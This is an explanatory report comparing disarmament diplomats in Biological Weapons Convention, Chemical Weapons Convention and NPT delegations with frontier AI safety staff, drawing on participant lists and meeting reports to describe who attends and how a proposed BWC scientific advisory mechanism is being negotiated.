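# Disarmament Diplomats and Frontier AI Safety Staff: Who They Are and Where They Meet

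## Who are disarmament diplomats and frontier AI safety staff?

Disarmament diplomats are officials who represent their governments in meetings on weapons treaties, usually on behalf of a foreign ministry. Frontier AI safety staff are people employed to study, test for or reduce severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their job is only a few years old, while diplomats have negotiated over weapons for generations. Both groups now have to deal with the possibility of an AI model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and their work comes closest on biological weapons.

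### The three treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, to destroy any they have, to help nobody else obtain them, and to prevent anyone on their territory from making them. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, states may hold dangerous microbes and toxins in the types and quantities that protective or peaceful work justifies, so the same culture can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 member states. No organisation enforces the treaty or inspects members' compliance. Its only standing body is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small team in UNODA's Geneva branch that, according to the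 United Nations Library Geneva, runs the official meetings and helps members carry out the treaty. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that five ISU staff and an intern served the annual meeting in December 2025.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons. Article I, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, also bans military preparations to use them and helping anyone else do any of these things. Members must destroy their stocks and destroy or convert the plants that made them. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements it from The Hague with its own inspectors. According to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any member that doubts another's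 compliance can request a surprise inspection, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. However, NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* notes that the 41 states on the organisation's Executive Council can block such an inspection by a three-quarters majority. NTI gives the OPCW's budget as €80.5 million. The BWC's annual budget is about US$2 million, based on a report by CBW Events (2025), Richard Guthrie's reporting service from the Geneva meetings, that US$600,000 was roughly 30 per cent of it. Inspectors account for much of this roughly fortyfold gap, but it also means that far fewer people work on biological weapons as permanent international staff.

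The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the first group consists of the five states that had built and tested a nuclear device by 1 January 1967. They may not pass the weapons on, the other members may not acquire them, and all members must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lists 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea left in 2003. The NPT has no organisation of its own like the OPCW. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body in Vienna, check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material into making them. Members also hold a review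 conference every five years to seek agreement on next steps. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT 2026)* (2026) reports that the latest conference closed in New York in May 2026 without a consensus outcome, as did the previous two.

### Delegations, missions and the Conference on Disarmament

A delegation is the group of people a state sends to a particular meeting. A permanent mission is the office a state keeps year-round at an international organisation. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Representation of States* (1975), a mission's functions include representing the state, negotiating, protecting the state's interests, and finding out what goes on in the organisation and reporting it home. The convention defines a delegate as anyone a state designates to represent it. The definition does not require any particular training or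 profession, so a government can send a career ambassador, an army officer or a professor of virology. It also does not fix the number of delegates. For the BWC meeting of December 2025, the Bahamas registered one person and Brazil seventeen, according to UNODA's *Provisional list of participants* (2025).

Delegates negotiate text that BWC meetings agree by consensus, so a single objecting delegation can hold up the rest. The December 2025 meeting could not adopt its programme of work. A week of negotiation in August 2026, which Guthrie followed in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), illustrates the job. Delegates had a draft report with text agreed in formal session highlighted in green and text agreed only in informal talks highlighted in yellow. On the opening day, several delegations declined to turn yellow paragraphs green, including some they had accepted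 in the informal talks. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody." On the second day, delegates stopped over an old conference document's use of the word "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every other year. They settled the meaning by checking the other five official languages, none of which had the ambiguity.

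Some of these diplomats also sit in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body of 65 states that meets in Geneva for 24 weeks a year. It is easy to confuse with the treaty meetings because it covers the same subject and involves many of the same people, but its task is to negotiate new treaties, and it has no role in running existing ones. According to UNODA's *Conference on Disarmament*, the Conference and its predecessors negotiated the NPT, the BWC and the CWC. It works by consensus. In a March 2022 decision, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), its members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. When Pakistan took over the rotating presidency in August 2026, The Express Tribune's *Pakistan takes helm at UN disarmament body* (2026) still described several of the Conference's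 issues as deadlocked for years.

The Conference matters to the BWC mainly because the diplomats posted to it also cover biological weapons. France, Germany, India, Italy and Japan each keep a mission accredited specifically to the Conference, separate from their general UN mission, and in December 2025 each sent the ambassador from that mission to lead its BWC delegation. Although its negotiations are stalled, the Conference therefore still sustains a number of specialised disarmament posts in Geneva.

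### What frontier AI safety staff do

On the AI side, work on biological weapons begins before a company releases a model, when staff test whether it would help someone obtain, grow or spread a dangerous pathogen. The cheapest method is a written exam. The model answers questions about laboratory problems, such as why a virus culture has failed, and testers compare its score with that of trained virologists. In red teaming, specialists play an attacker and try over a long conversation to draw out help that the model should withhold. The most demanding method is an uplift study, in which researchers give volunteers a task, let some of them use the model and restrict the others to the ordinary internet, then compare the two groups' results. Only an uplift study measures whether the model makes a person more capable, but such studies are slow and expensive, so staff often have to reason from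 exam scores.

If the tests raise concerns, staff build safeguards. They train the model to decline certain requests and run a classifier, a smaller program that reads the conversation and blocks answers that appear to help with a weapon. Other staff watch for accounts that repeatedly make such requests and decide which legitimate scientists should have looser limits, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask nearly the same question. Staff also advise governments by explaining test results to officials, proposing the capability level at which a company should have to add protections, and commenting on draft laws.

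Frontier AI safety staff work for four kinds of employer, which differ in the access and influence their staff have. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI own the models, so their staff can alter a model or argue for delaying it. AI safety institutes are government bodies, though Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff test models largely by agreement with the companies and can report concerns directly to ministers or officials. Independent testing organisations write and run evaluations, sometimes under contract to a company. One is SecureBio, a US non-profit that designs biology tests for AI models. Staff at think tanks and university centres mostly have no special access to the models and work through publications, briefings and private meetings.

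The categories overlap. RAND, an American research institute best known for policy studies, also tests AI models. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* describes a newer programme that works directly with diplomats, holding private round tables for officials who handle AI in foreign ministries. The programme's founders argue that international work on advanced AI lacks the experienced practitioners, expert networks and established venues that nuclear security, climate and trade built up over decades. They have an interest in saying so, since the programme exists to fill that gap. But the field's short history supports them at least in part, as government-hosted AI summits began only in 2023.

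### Why both groups deal with the same risk

The BWC was written in the early 1970s, but its wording already covers AI. The treaty bans weapons by purpose, so it applies whether a person or a program designed the pathogen. Each member state must also prevent biological weapons on its own territory, and this duty covers private individuals, including a resident who tries to make a weapon with a chatbot's help. Each state chooses how to meet this duty. It might pass a law on AI models, control the sale of synthetic DNA, or rely on ordinary criminal law.

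NTI gives two reasons why nobody has found a workable way to verify the BWC: any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, and non-state groups might be able to as well. An aspiring nuclear power, by contrast, needs fissile material, which is scarce and which IAEA inspectors track. Where materials and equipment are common, a lack of know-how is a larger part of what stops an attacker, and an AI model might supply that know-how. Much of AI companies' concern with biology rests on this argument. How much difference the know-how makes is open to dispute, because growing and handling a pathogen also takes practical skill learned in a laboratory.

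Diplomats have begun to make the connection in formal sessions. The August 2026 talks were held by a Working Group that BWC members set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, two decades after negotiations on a legally binding addition to it collapsed. The group must report to the next review conference in 2027, and scientific developments are one of its seven topics. In his opening remarks on 17 August, according to CBW Events, Meyer cited recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature. He warned that "a gap may emerge" between such capabilities and governments' collective ability to understand how to govern them and prevent misuse.

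That is an official statement, not a technical assessment. Meyer was urging delegations to finish a report with ten working days left, and the remarks Guthrie recorded include no estimate of how likely misuse is. They also concern a different kind of AI from the one large AI companies mostly work on. Scientists who design viruses generally use specialised models that learn from genetic sequences, while company safety staff worry mainly about general-purpose assistants that could guide a less expert person through a project. Someone could use both together, but a safeguard on a chatbot does not affect a separate design tool.

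The tone is calmer at the OPCW, which convened a group of experts on AI. The organisation's presentation, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI offers clear opportunities, that the OPCW is well placed to mitigate the risks, and that human control must remain central. The experts addressed only the science and left political questions to the Director-General and the member states. Diplomats have also discussed AI as a possible aid to disarmament. At the December 2025 BWC meeting, the United States hosted a side event, outside the official programme, on its president's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty. CBW Events found many aspects of the idea unresolved, but took the presence of a US under secretary of state as a sign of serious political attention.

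### What the evidence can support

The two groups are not equally well documented. The UN publishes a list of participants for BWC meetings, with names, job titles and employers, so anyone can count how many delegates at a given meeting came from a foreign ministry, a defence ministry or a laboratory. The job titles are often vague. China, for example, registered two people from its defence ministry simply as "Expert", without a subject. Entries also don't show what delegates studied, how long they have held their posts, or whether they spoke. The provisional list records who registered, and some of those people may not have attended.

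AI employers publish nothing equivalent to the participant lists of disarmament meetings. Most companies do not list their safety staff, and those working on biological weapons have security reasons to keep a low profile. The available sources are staff pages, author lists on technical papers, job adverts and surveys, each with its own bias. Author lists favour researchers over policy staff, job adverts describe the person an employer hoped to find, and surveys cover only people who chose to answer. A percentage from a participant list comes from counting the people at one meeting, while a percentage from a survey of AI staff is an estimate for a population whose exact size is unknown, so only large differences between the two deserve much trust.

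There is also no agreed definition of AI safety staff. Borderline cases include a biologist who spends three weeks writing test questions under contract and an engineer whose classifier blocks biological, chemical and cyber requests alike. A moderator who suspends suspicious accounts may reduce the risk as much as either of them, without having "safety" in their job title. The wide definition, anyone an employer pays to study, test for or reduce severe risks from frontier AI, includes all three. A narrow definition limited to full-time biosecurity researchers would make the group smaller and more scientific, and so less like the diplomats. The diplomatic side has a milder version of this problem, because a health official who joins a delegation for one week a year is legally a delegate but not a diplomat by profession.

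## Who sits in national delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention?

Most national delegations to the BWC consist of diplomats who already work in Geneva. For the annual Meeting of States Parties in December 2025, 118 member states registered 501 people, according to the provisional list from UNODA. Sixty-five of those delegations, or 55 per cent, came entirely from the state's own mission in Geneva. Another 12 included officials from the foreign ministry at home but nobody from elsewhere in government. The other 41 had at least one person from outside the foreign service, for example from a defence ministry, a public health agency or a university.

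### Counting states and counting people

These figures are based only on the employer printed beside each name. A delegation is mission-only if everyone in it works for the state's mission in Geneva. Interns count as mission staff, and so do the military officers whom some missions employ as advisers, so Austria and Mexico are mission-only although each registered a colonel. A delegation with even one official from the foreign ministry in the capital is not mission-only. If anyone comes from another domestic body, such as a health ministry or a national laboratory, the delegation is counted among the 41, however many diplomats it includes.

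A few cases needed judgement. Saudi Arabia described ten of its 14 delegates only as "Member", and it counts among the 41 because two of the ten are generals. The State of Palestine gave one delegate's office as "Multilateral Affairs Sector", which sounds like part of a foreign ministry. Reclassifying either would change a total by one. The list is also provisional, and UNODA's draft report of the meeting names 119 delegations because the Holy See also took part. The other 70 of the treaty's 189 members sent nobody.

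Delegations are usually small. The median delegation had three people, 29 had two, and 14 had one. The ten largest had 146 of the 501 delegates, so a group's share of delegates can differ from its share of states. The 41 delegations that included someone from outside the foreign service came from about a third of the states present but had 293 members, or 58 per cent of all delegates.

More than half of those 293 were diplomats too. Across all 118 delegations, only 124 to 142 people, roughly a quarter, worked outside a foreign ministry or mission. The range depends on how one classifies the Saudi "members", four Brazilian officers in a military adviser's office, and four staff of a British counter-proliferation centre that spans two ministries. Six countries (Russia, Uganda, Kenya, Brazil, South Korea and the United States) supplied 59 of the 124.

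National wealth does not explain well which delegations included someone from outside the foreign service. Fifteen of the 26 African delegations did, compared with nine of the 25 from the European Union and two of the 16 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Libya sent five members of its National Biosafety and Bioethics Committee and no diplomats. Uganda's 14 delegates included its chief government chemist, two immigration officers and a state attorney. Italy, Norway, Ireland and Denmark sent only mission staff.

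Part of the explanation may be which part of government is responsible for the treaty. Members name a national contact point, an official who handles BWC business at home. Kenya's works at the national science commission, Namibia's is a colonel in the defence ministry, and Zambia's is in the foreign ministry. When the contact point is a scientist or a military officer, sending that person to Geneva gives the delegation technical knowledge without having to recruit an expert. This is a guess based on a few titles, and the list doesn't include reasons for anyone's presence.

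### Six delegations compared

The differences are easier to see in individual delegations. The table sorts six of them by employer.

| Delegation, December 2025 | Total | Geneva mission | Foreign ministry | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 24 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Brazil | 17 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| United States | 17 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Kenya | 13 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Germany | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| San Marino | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

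Russia's delegation was the largest. Nine of its delegates came from health bodies: four from the health ministry, four from Rospotrebnadzor, the agency responsible for consumer protection and public health, and one from the Federal Medical Biological Agency. Three came from the defence ministry, and one each from the industry ministry and the veterinary service. A foreign ministry official led the delegation, with four others from that ministry, two of them interpreters. The mix suits Russia's agenda at these meetings. According to CBW Events, Russia pressed in August 2026 for members to consider its proposal on military laboratories overseas, and health and defence staff can brief the diplomats on that subject.

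Brazil's 17 delegates included six military officers. Two were colonels from the defence ministry, and four worked in an Office of the Military Advisor, which the table lists as part of the mission. The other 11 were four diplomats from Brazil's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament and seven civilians from the presidency and the ministries of science, agriculture and health. Brazil had a particular reason to send a large delegation, because its ambassador chairs the Working Group, which had met in Geneva the week before.

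In the US delegation, an under secretary of state led nine colleagues from the State Department, three people from the Department of War (formerly Defense), two from the Department of Energy and two from the Department of Health and Human Services. A delegate's employer can be a poor guide to their expertise. One of the two health officials advised on pandemic influenza and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while the other was the department's principal deputy general counsel.

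Kenya's delegation was the most technical of the six, with three diplomats among its 13 members. The top official in the country's science and research department led it, with the ambassador in Geneva as an alternate. The other members included two people from the science commission, two lecturers from Kenyatta University, a director of veterinary research, a deputy director from the national medical research institute, the head of police forensics and a biosecurity expert from the interior ministry.

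Germany registered its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, his deputy and an intern. It had experts to draw on, since it had sent a public health specialist and an academic researcher to a BWC meeting four months earlier. Ten delegations registered an intern, most of them as additional staff, but San Marino's only delegate was an intern at its Geneva mission, listed as head of delegation.

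None of these large delegations made much use of its specialists in the formal sessions. According to UNODA's draft report, the final meeting was on 15 December, the first of three scheduled days. Members failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

### Job titles are a weak guide to expertise

The lists don't give degrees, and delegations use the title "Dr" inconsistently. The head of Kenya's science commission is listed as "Mr" in August 2025 and "Dr" in December, and the chair of Libya's biosafety committee changed from "Mr" to professor over the same period. Russia listed most of its delegates from Moscow as "Expert of the Delegation", regardless of their jobs. One of these experts is listed under the health ministry in December, while someone with the same name is listed under the foreign ministry in August.

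Sorting by employer also hides some scientists. In August 2025 the US State Department sent a "Physical Scientist" from its office for chemical and biological treaties, and South Africa's foreign ministry sent two "Biological and Chemical Researchers". All three count as foreign ministry staff. The reverse error also occurs, as with the American lawyer. The count is therefore good evidence of which institutions take part in BWC diplomacy, but much weaker evidence of how many delegates could judge a claim about pathogen engineering.

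No national delegate on either the August or the December list has a job title that mentions artificial intelligence, though some must follow the subject. The closest matches are two Singaporean defence officials whose field is "International Security & Emerging Technologies" and a US science and technology adviser from the Department of Energy. People with AI in their titles did attend on behalf of non-governmental organisations.

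### Do technical meetings draw more scientists?

The annual Meeting of States Parties mostly handles administrative matters such as budgets and dates. The Working Group discusses verification, national laws and scientific developments, so one would expect governments to send it more technical people. The BWC Working Group's *List of participants* (2025), from its two-week session in August 2025, can be used to check this.

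The August list contains 122 member states and 479 people, close to the December totals. Under the same coding rule, about 49 delegations (40 per cent) included someone from outside the foreign service, compared with 41 (35 per cent) in December. Between 31 and 35 delegations in August had at least one person from a health, agriculture, science or laboratory body, compared with 22 to 24 in December. These figures are ranges because some titles were unclear. Technical meetings seem to draw more scientists, but even in August at least seven in ten delegations had nobody from a scientific body.

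Some governments clearly chose delegates to suit the meeting. Germany sent seven delegates in August, including one from the Robert Koch Institute, its national public health agency, and one from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. Bulgaria sent four people in August, including a counsellor, a professor from the Military Medical Academy and the director of a veterinary institute, but only the counsellor in December. In August, Ireland brought a microbiologist from Trinity College Dublin, and Thailand brought a biosafety officer from its genetic engineering centre. Neither delegation had a scientist in December. Morocco sent only the director of its national hygiene institute in August, and three mission diplomats in December.

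Other delegations grew or added public health staff in December. Russia's doubled from 12 in August to 24 in December, and Brazil's went from eight to 17. South Korea sent nobody from its disease control agency in August and four people in December. Kazakhstan sent two mission diplomats to the August session, but its December delegation of seven included the director of its national centre for especially dangerous infections.

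One reason is probably the calendar. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) was prepared for a session on 8–12 December, and the annual meeting opened the following Monday, so experts who had travelled for the Working Group could stay on. If many did, the December list contains more scientists than an annual meeting would attract on its own, and the difference between the two kinds of meeting is larger than it appears in the figures. Two lists are also a weak basis for a general rule, especially since the August list is final and the December list is not.

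Some delegates register for more than one meeting. All eight of Brazil's August delegates registered again in December, as did eight of Kenya's 11. This continuity matters because diplomats rotate to new posts every few years, though a laboratory director or a ministry specialist may stay longer. An Algerian police official on the August 2025 list has the same name and employer as one on a list from 2018.

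### Sponsored experts and one-person delegations

The ISU runs a sponsorship programme that pays for experts from developing member states to attend meetings. According to CBW Events, it brought 33 of them to Geneva in August 2026, with money from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union. If that session was about as large as the one a year earlier, sponsored experts made up roughly 7 per cent of national delegates.

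Sponsored experts are a small share of participants but could be a large share of the technical staff, since fewer than 150 people on the December 2025 list came from outside the foreign service. This comparison is loose because a sponsored "expert" may be a lawyer or a policy official. The participant lists also do not identify who was sponsored, so the strong African attendance in December cannot be attributed to sponsorship.

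The programme also depends on voluntary donors, one of which, the EU, is not a member of the treaty. Member states now disagree about whether to allow such donors for a separate fund that would support international cooperation in biology. At the August 2026 session, the United States opposed letting that fund accept money from sources other than member states. Every other delegation that addressed the issue in the plenary debate on 18 August wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands had warned that it was unlikely to give money of its own if the EU could not contribute. India pointed out that the fund was originally supposed to come from members' compulsory dues and had become voluntary only as a concession to reach consensus. The dispute did not cover the sponsorship programme, but the same objection could be made to its EU funding.

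Sponsorship adds knowledge to small delegations, but they are still short of people. On the third day of the August session, the chair split the negotiations into parallel groups, each on a cluster of issues, and five of them met that day. Smaller delegations told Guthrie of CBW Events that they could not follow everything, and he noted that several had just one person available most of the time. The December 2025 list suggests the problem is common, since 88 of its 118 delegations had fewer than five people, too few to cover five simultaneous meetings. A state with one diplomat in Geneva has to choose between the group on science and the group on, say, verification, while larger states can send a scientist to one and a lawyer to the other.

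### How scientific advice has reached the treaty

The BWC has no scientific panel of its own. Article XII requires review conferences to take account of new scientific and technological developments but does not assign anyone to report on them. For most of the treaty's life, governments have supplied that information, either in written papers or through the people they chose for their delegations.

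Members have tried several formats for expert discussion. In 1992 and 1993 a group of governmental experts, known as VEREX, made a technical assessment of 21 possible ways to verify the treaty. Its work led to the negotiations that collapsed in 2001. From 2003 members held yearly Meetings of Experts, usually some months before the annual political meeting. The chair could invite outside specialists as "Guests of the Meeting", who gave presentations but did not take part in decisions. Scientific developments became a standing agenda item in 2012, and from 2018 one of five separate expert meetings each year covered them.

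Some states sent only diplomats to the first of the BWC's five expert meetings in 2018. The participant list (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2018) opens with Algeria, Angola and Argentina. Algeria sent a lieutenant-colonel from the army's central hospital, a senior police officer and a diplomat from its mission. Angola sent three diplomats, and Argentina sent its ambassador and a mission secretary. Delegations varied in much the same way in 2025.

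Under these formats, nobody was responsible for following a field such as AI-assisted virus design from year to year and telling all members at once what had changed. Scientists in national delegations speak for their governments, so they can be asked to defend a position as well as explain a fact. Guests could speak more freely, but they came for a single meeting.

### The proposed advisory mechanism

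The 2022 review conference agreed in principle to fill this gap. It proposed one mechanism for reviewing science and technology and another for international cooperation and assistance. It asked the Working Group to recommend how each should work, and neither can start without those recommendations.

The draft would give the science mechanism a Review Group, a smaller Reporting Committee, a bureau to run its affairs and temporary working groups for particular subjects. CBW Events reported that delegates agreed in August 2026 that the Review Group would report to member states every year and that review conferences would receive a compilation covering five years. This settled a disagreement between states that wanted timely annual reports and states that wanted only the five-yearly conference to consider them. In a United Nations transcript of the August talks, the chair reads out a paragraph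 under which the review conference would assess the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate.

Delegates have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, not as government representatives. This is the largest departure from existing practice, and it makes the choice of individuals politically sensitive. The draft's wording on geography and gender was still disputed. Niger proposed replacing equitable geographical "distribution" with "representation", and "with due reflection of" with "reflecting". Niger explained that its version described an actual outcome, while the older phrase described only an aspiration. Many delegations supported the proposal. Only the United States did not join a consensus on the disputed words, and Guthrie recorded no explanation for its position.

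The usual objection to firm geographical rules is that expertise is unevenly spread, so a quota might exclude the best-qualified candidate. In the December 2025 delegations, African states were more likely than EU states to bring someone from a health ministry, a laboratory or another domestic body. This suggests that many African states would have candidates to put forward, which partly answers the objection. But the delegations do not show whether those candidates would include specialists in newer fields such as AI model testing, who are concentrated in a few countries. Even if a rule on overall balance were met, two or three states could still dominate a working group on one narrow subject.

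Delegates also disagreed about conflicts of interest. The draft would have experts declare them, and several delegations asked what would happen if someone did not. They said the declaration might have little effect without a penalty. It was also unclear whether the state that nominated the expert should share the blame. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, thought the worry overstated because experts who make false declarations can damage their reputations and lose later appointments and funding. His argument is more convincing for academics who depend on such appointments than for people in industry or government scientists whose employers want a particular answer. South Korea's delegation already includes an official from a biotechnology trade association, which causes no difficulty because delegates are expected to represent interests. On an independent panel, the same person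 would have to declare that job.

Talk of nominating states also implies that governments would control who joins the panel. An AI company's biosecurity researcher could bring knowledge that few delegations have, but a government would have to nominate them. They would probably also have to declare that their employer had a direct commercial interest in the panel's findings about AI models.

### Why the mechanism is still a draft

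Much of the difficulty lies outside science. Many developing countries care most about cooperation that gives them equipment, training and technology for peaceful biology, and negotiators have tied the cooperation mechanism to the science panel. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two texts would mirror each other. A dispute over export licences or the cooperation fund can therefore delay the science panel. The chair had also set aside the broader questions of whether the new bodies would have to work by consensus and what powers the annual meeting should have over them. A consensus rule could matter a great deal because it might let a single participant block a scientific finding.

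The Working Group meant to finish in December 2025 but could not complete a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and it added a session in February 2026. CBW Events (2026) reported that delegates spent most of one day of that session on the science mechanism. That day, Russia suggested that delegates were only giving the text a first reading, and the chair firmly rejected this.

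CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. The agreed parts include rules on the composition of the Reporting Committee and on replacing members who leave early. But all agreement is provisional until members accept the whole document, and the remaining 6.5 per cent contains the hardest questions. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the chair hopes the 2027 review conference can put the decisions into effect at once, because further preparation could delay them until the following conference in 2032.

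Italy's ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates on the final day of the August session that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". It was his last working day in Geneva. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might do better. He thought the obvious candidate was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Scientific advice there could support investigations of alleged attacks, and because the Protocol has no provision on peaceful cooperation, its members would not have to negotiate a mechanism for cooperation in exchange for one on scientific advice.

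## Who represents states under the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties?

Diplomats lead for most states under these treaties too, but they share the work with the permanent inspectors of the OPCW and the IAEA. Governments keep specialised offices at home to deal with the inspectors, and some staff from those offices join delegations. In a sample of 24 delegations to the August 2022 NPT Review Conference, 81 per cent of delegates worked for a foreign ministry or a mission. Most of the others came from an atomic energy body or a nuclear regulator.

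### Four kinds of post under the CWC

A state's representative to the OPCW is usually an ambassador, who is often also ambassador to the Netherlands. The convention lets a government appoint whomever it likes, and ambassadors rely on colleagues for expertise in chemistry. They attend the annual conference of all members, and some also sit on the Executive Council, which supervises the organisation between conferences. The job involves negotiating and working out how other states will vote, since the Council can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, whereas BWC meetings need consensus.

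Many of those colleagues work in the national authority, an office that Article VII of the convention requires every member to have. It collects declarations from companies that make or use the chemicals the treaty controls, forwards them to The Hague, and receives inspectors. Each government decides where to put the office and how to staff it. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, and the Commerce Department handles most dealings with industry. Australia gave the job to its Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, and the Czech Republic to its State Office for Nuclear Safety. Both offices also deal with the IAEA, so the same small staff can follow two treaties. The BWC has national contact points, but a contact point may be a single official who has other duties and collects no declarations from industry.

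Inspectors work for the OPCW. Article VIII bars them from taking instructions from any government, including their own, though only citizens of member states may hold the post. They include analytical chemists, production technologists, munitions specialists and medical staff. Production technologists need a background in chemistry or engineering to judge whether the reactors and pipes at a site fit what the owner declared. Many munitions specialists learned their trade in the armed forces. Before inspectors can visit any country, the OPCW sends member governments their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience, and each government has 30 days to refuse any of them.

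The Scientific Advisory Board is a part-time panel of 25 scientists who advise the Director-General, the head of the OPCW. Article VIII requires the Director-General to consult member states and then choose members for their expertise in relevant scientific fields. Members serve as individuals. Typical members are university chemists and scientists from government defence laboratories. Serving as an individual is a weaker guarantee of independence for a defence scientist, whose government still pays their salary, than for a professor with a permanent university post.

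Under the same article, the Director-General can set up temporary working groups of scientific experts after consulting the board, and states can submit lists of candidates. The OPCW's working group on AI is one such group. The article requires members to have scientific expertise, but not to belong to the board or to have worked in chemistry, so a machine-learning researcher can qualify as readily as a toxicologist.

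### Who attends an NPT Review Conference

An NPT Review Conference lasts four weeks and brings together a wider range of officials. UNODA's provisional list of participants for the August 2022 conference gives their names and posts. The sample is the first 24 delegations in alphabetical order, from Albania to Denmark, with 213 people. The table lists separately the nine delegations that included anyone from outside the foreign service and combines the other 15.

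| Delegation, August 2022 | Total | Foreign ministry and missions | Defence | Atomic energy and nuclear research | Regulator | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 33 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Canada | 26 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Argentina | 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 13 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Austria | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Czech Republic | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
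| Burkina Faso | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Botswana | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Algeria | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other 15 delegations | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 24 | 213 | 173 | 7 | 13 | 18 | 2 |

As in the BWC counts, military advisers posted to a mission count as mission staff. Counting the three of them as defence staff instead would raise the defence total to ten. Australia's safeguards office belongs to the foreign affairs portfolio, and counting its seven staff under the foreign ministry would cut the number of delegates from outside the foreign service from 40 to 33. Two of China's three nuclear specialists came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads.

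Australia's delegation shows how many parts of its foreign service a large state can draw on. An assistant minister for foreign affairs led it. Six members came from the mission in New York, six from the one in Vienna, two from Geneva and one from the embassy in Washington. Nine were officials from Canberra, including an ambassador for arms control. The other eight were the seven safeguards staff, including their office's director-general, and an international affairs manager from the national nuclear research organisation.

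Bhutan sent its ambassador to the UN in New York and the ambassador's deputy, and the provisional list describes each as head of delegation. Bolivia and Costa Rica also registered two people each. A review conference divides its work among three main committees and their subsidiary bodies, so a delegation of two is as short-staffed as the small delegations at the BWC, and it must also cover the rest of the UN's agenda. Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, the president of the 2026 conference, told *Arms Control Today* beforehand that he wanted delegations "no matter how big or small" to be able to take part in every meeting (Kimball and Flatoff 2026, *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference*).

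The nuclear delegations were larger than those at the BWC meeting of December 2025, with a median of seven people against three, but a smaller share of their members came from outside the foreign service, about 19 per cent in the sample compared with roughly a quarter at the BWC. Of the 40 people from outside the foreign service in the nuclear sample, 31 came from the atomic energy, nuclear research and regulatory bodies counted in the table, whereas those at the BWC came from many kinds of institution. Seventeen of the 24 nuclear delegations had nobody from an atomic energy body or a regulator. Only the Czech delegation had a leader from outside the foreign service, the head of the nuclear regulator.

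The alphabetical sample is rough. It includes China but none of the other four nuclear-weapon states, and it omits Iran and Japan, whose delegations may be quite different. The list was also open to corrections for 12 days after UNODA issued it. Repeating the count for 2026 would require the list in Part III of that conference's final document, which the United Nations has published.

Some states send technical people to Vienna and diplomats to New York. All eight of Albania's delegates to the 2022 review conference in New York held diplomatic posts, but its delegation to the IAEA's 68th General Conference in 2024 included the vice-director of the Institute of Applied Nuclear Physics, according to the IAEA's participant list. Algeria sent atomic energy officials to both conferences, including Abdelhamid Mellah, who attended each as a commissioner. A state's review conference delegation is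 therefore a poor measure of its nuclear expertise, since its experts may attend other meetings instead.

The people in charge tend to be generalists with some experience of weapons issues. According to UNODA, Viet has degrees in international relations and law, and his earlier posts covered Southeast Asian relations, development goals and Vietnam's term on the Security Council. He had also worked on Vietnam's ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty and taken part in a UN disarmament fellowship in 2005. Gustavo Zlauvinen, the Argentine who presided over the 2022 conference, is listed in his country's delegation as director of chemical weapons at the foreign ministry. The rank of a delegation's leader can also change. Kimball and Flatoff reported in April 2026 that the chief of staff to an under secretary of state would lead the US delegation, whereas Senate-confirmed diplomats of ambassadorial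 rank had led it at the previous several review conferences.

### What IAEA inspectors do

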